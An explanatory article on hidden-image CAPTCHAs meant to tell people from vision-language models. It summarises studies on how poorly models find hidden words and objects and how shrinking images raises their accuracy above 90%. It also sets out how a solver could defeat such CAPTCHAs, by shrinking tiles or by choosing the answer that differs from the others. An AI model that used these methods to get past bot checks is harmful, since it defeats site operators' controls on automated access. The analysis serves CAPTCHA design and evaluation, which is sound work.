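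In the CAPTCHA, the visitor chooses one of four descriptions. One describes the hidden content, and the other three describe the visible scene, some at length to attract a language model. Of 23 people, 20 chose correctly on the first attempt. The models always chose a description of the scene, even on a second attempt.

They would have done better by picking one of the four answers at random, which is right 25% of the time and would pass 44% of the time given two independent attempts. A solver could also learn that three of the answers describe the scene and choose the fourth, without finding anything hidden.

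Requiring three correct answers in a row would reduce the success rate of guessing to 1.6%, but it would also reduce people's first-time pass rate from 87% to about 66%, if their mistakes are independent.

Most people who failed recognised a character from television but didn't know its name. GPT-4o similarly made out the shape of a hidden character in one picture but couldn't name it. Ding and colleagues counted only precise answers as correct, so the models may have detected that something was there in a few pictures and still scored 0%.

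### Making the picture smaller

People often find a hidden word by stepping back or squinting. In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) tried the equivalent with eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used 112 pictures, half with hidden text and half with hidden objects.

| | Hidden text | Hidden objects |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | 0–1.8% | 0–5.4% |
| Full size, with the answer suggested | 0–5.4% | 0–10.7% |
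| Shrunk to 32–128 pixels | 91–100% | 91–100% |

The models rarely found the target in full-size pictures, even when the researchers asked whether that particular word or object was there. Telling the models to zoom out or adjust the contrast didn't help. When the researchers shrank the pictures themselves, every model found more than 90% of the targets.

Shrinking a picture averages its pixels, much as blurring does. If a program reduces a picture from 512 pixels wide to 64, each new pixel is the average of a block of 64 old ones. A petal three pixels wide blends into its surroundings, while a letter stroke 40 pixels wide is still five pixels wide. Shrinking therefore removes most of the scene that interfered with the model's reading of the word, but keeps the word itself.

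Li and colleagues tried changing the brightness and contrast of one picture as a substitute for squinting, but it almost never helped. The result fits this explanation, since such changes leave the fine detail in place.

Li and colleagues didn't measure how well people did. Every picture contained a target, so their results don't show how often a model would report a word in a shrunken picture that had none, which matters in a grid where most tiles are wrong choices. The researchers also gave credit for a general category, such as "face", when the target was an object.

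Nobody appears to have tried shrinking the images in the GestaltBench grids. Shrinking would probably help models, because Pu and colleagues made their hidden words and animals with much the same image-generation method as Li and colleagues. A model that judged each shrunken tile with 91% accuracy would solve 43% of nine-tile challenges, and one with 98% accuracy would solve 83%. People would still do better on hidden words, but the CAPTCHA would no longer keep programs out.

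Shrinking the tiles might also reveal the animals drawn in symbols. Dense symbols look dark from a distance and sparse ones look light, so averaging them should produce something close to the original photograph. A model that shrank the tiles might even outperform people on animals hidden in scenes, where people solved only 32% of the grids.

A designer would find it hard to prevent this without also losing the human visitors. If people recognise the word by ignoring fine detail, a copy without that detail should still contain the word. Making the hidden word fainter would also make it harder for people to see. Li and colleagues found that people could no longer make out the target below a certain strength of hiding template.

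### Whether hidden pictures could work as a CAPTCHA

Even without shrinking, people failed a third of the 16 challenges, but under one rule of thumb mentioned earlier, they should pass more than 90% of the time. Using only hidden words would meet that standard if the 96.43% pass rate held up, but that figure comes from seven people and four challenges. Pu and colleagues warn that such puzzles may also disadvantage people with poor eyesight or a different first language.

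The models' scores are a poor guide to what a determined solver could do. In the naming test, the models had no tools and only one response per picture, and the paper doesn't mention tools for the grids. A model that can edit images could shrink a picture and look again. All three models in the grid test are also older than GPT-6 Astra, though a newer model wouldn't necessarily find more hidden targets without tools, given how GPT-5.5 compared with GPT-4o.

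Pu and colleagues present their CAPTCHA as a proof of concept and call for tests against solvers that adapt to it. A first test could repeat the 12 challenges that every model failed, with each tile shrunk to 64 pixels, and add some grids that contain no target.
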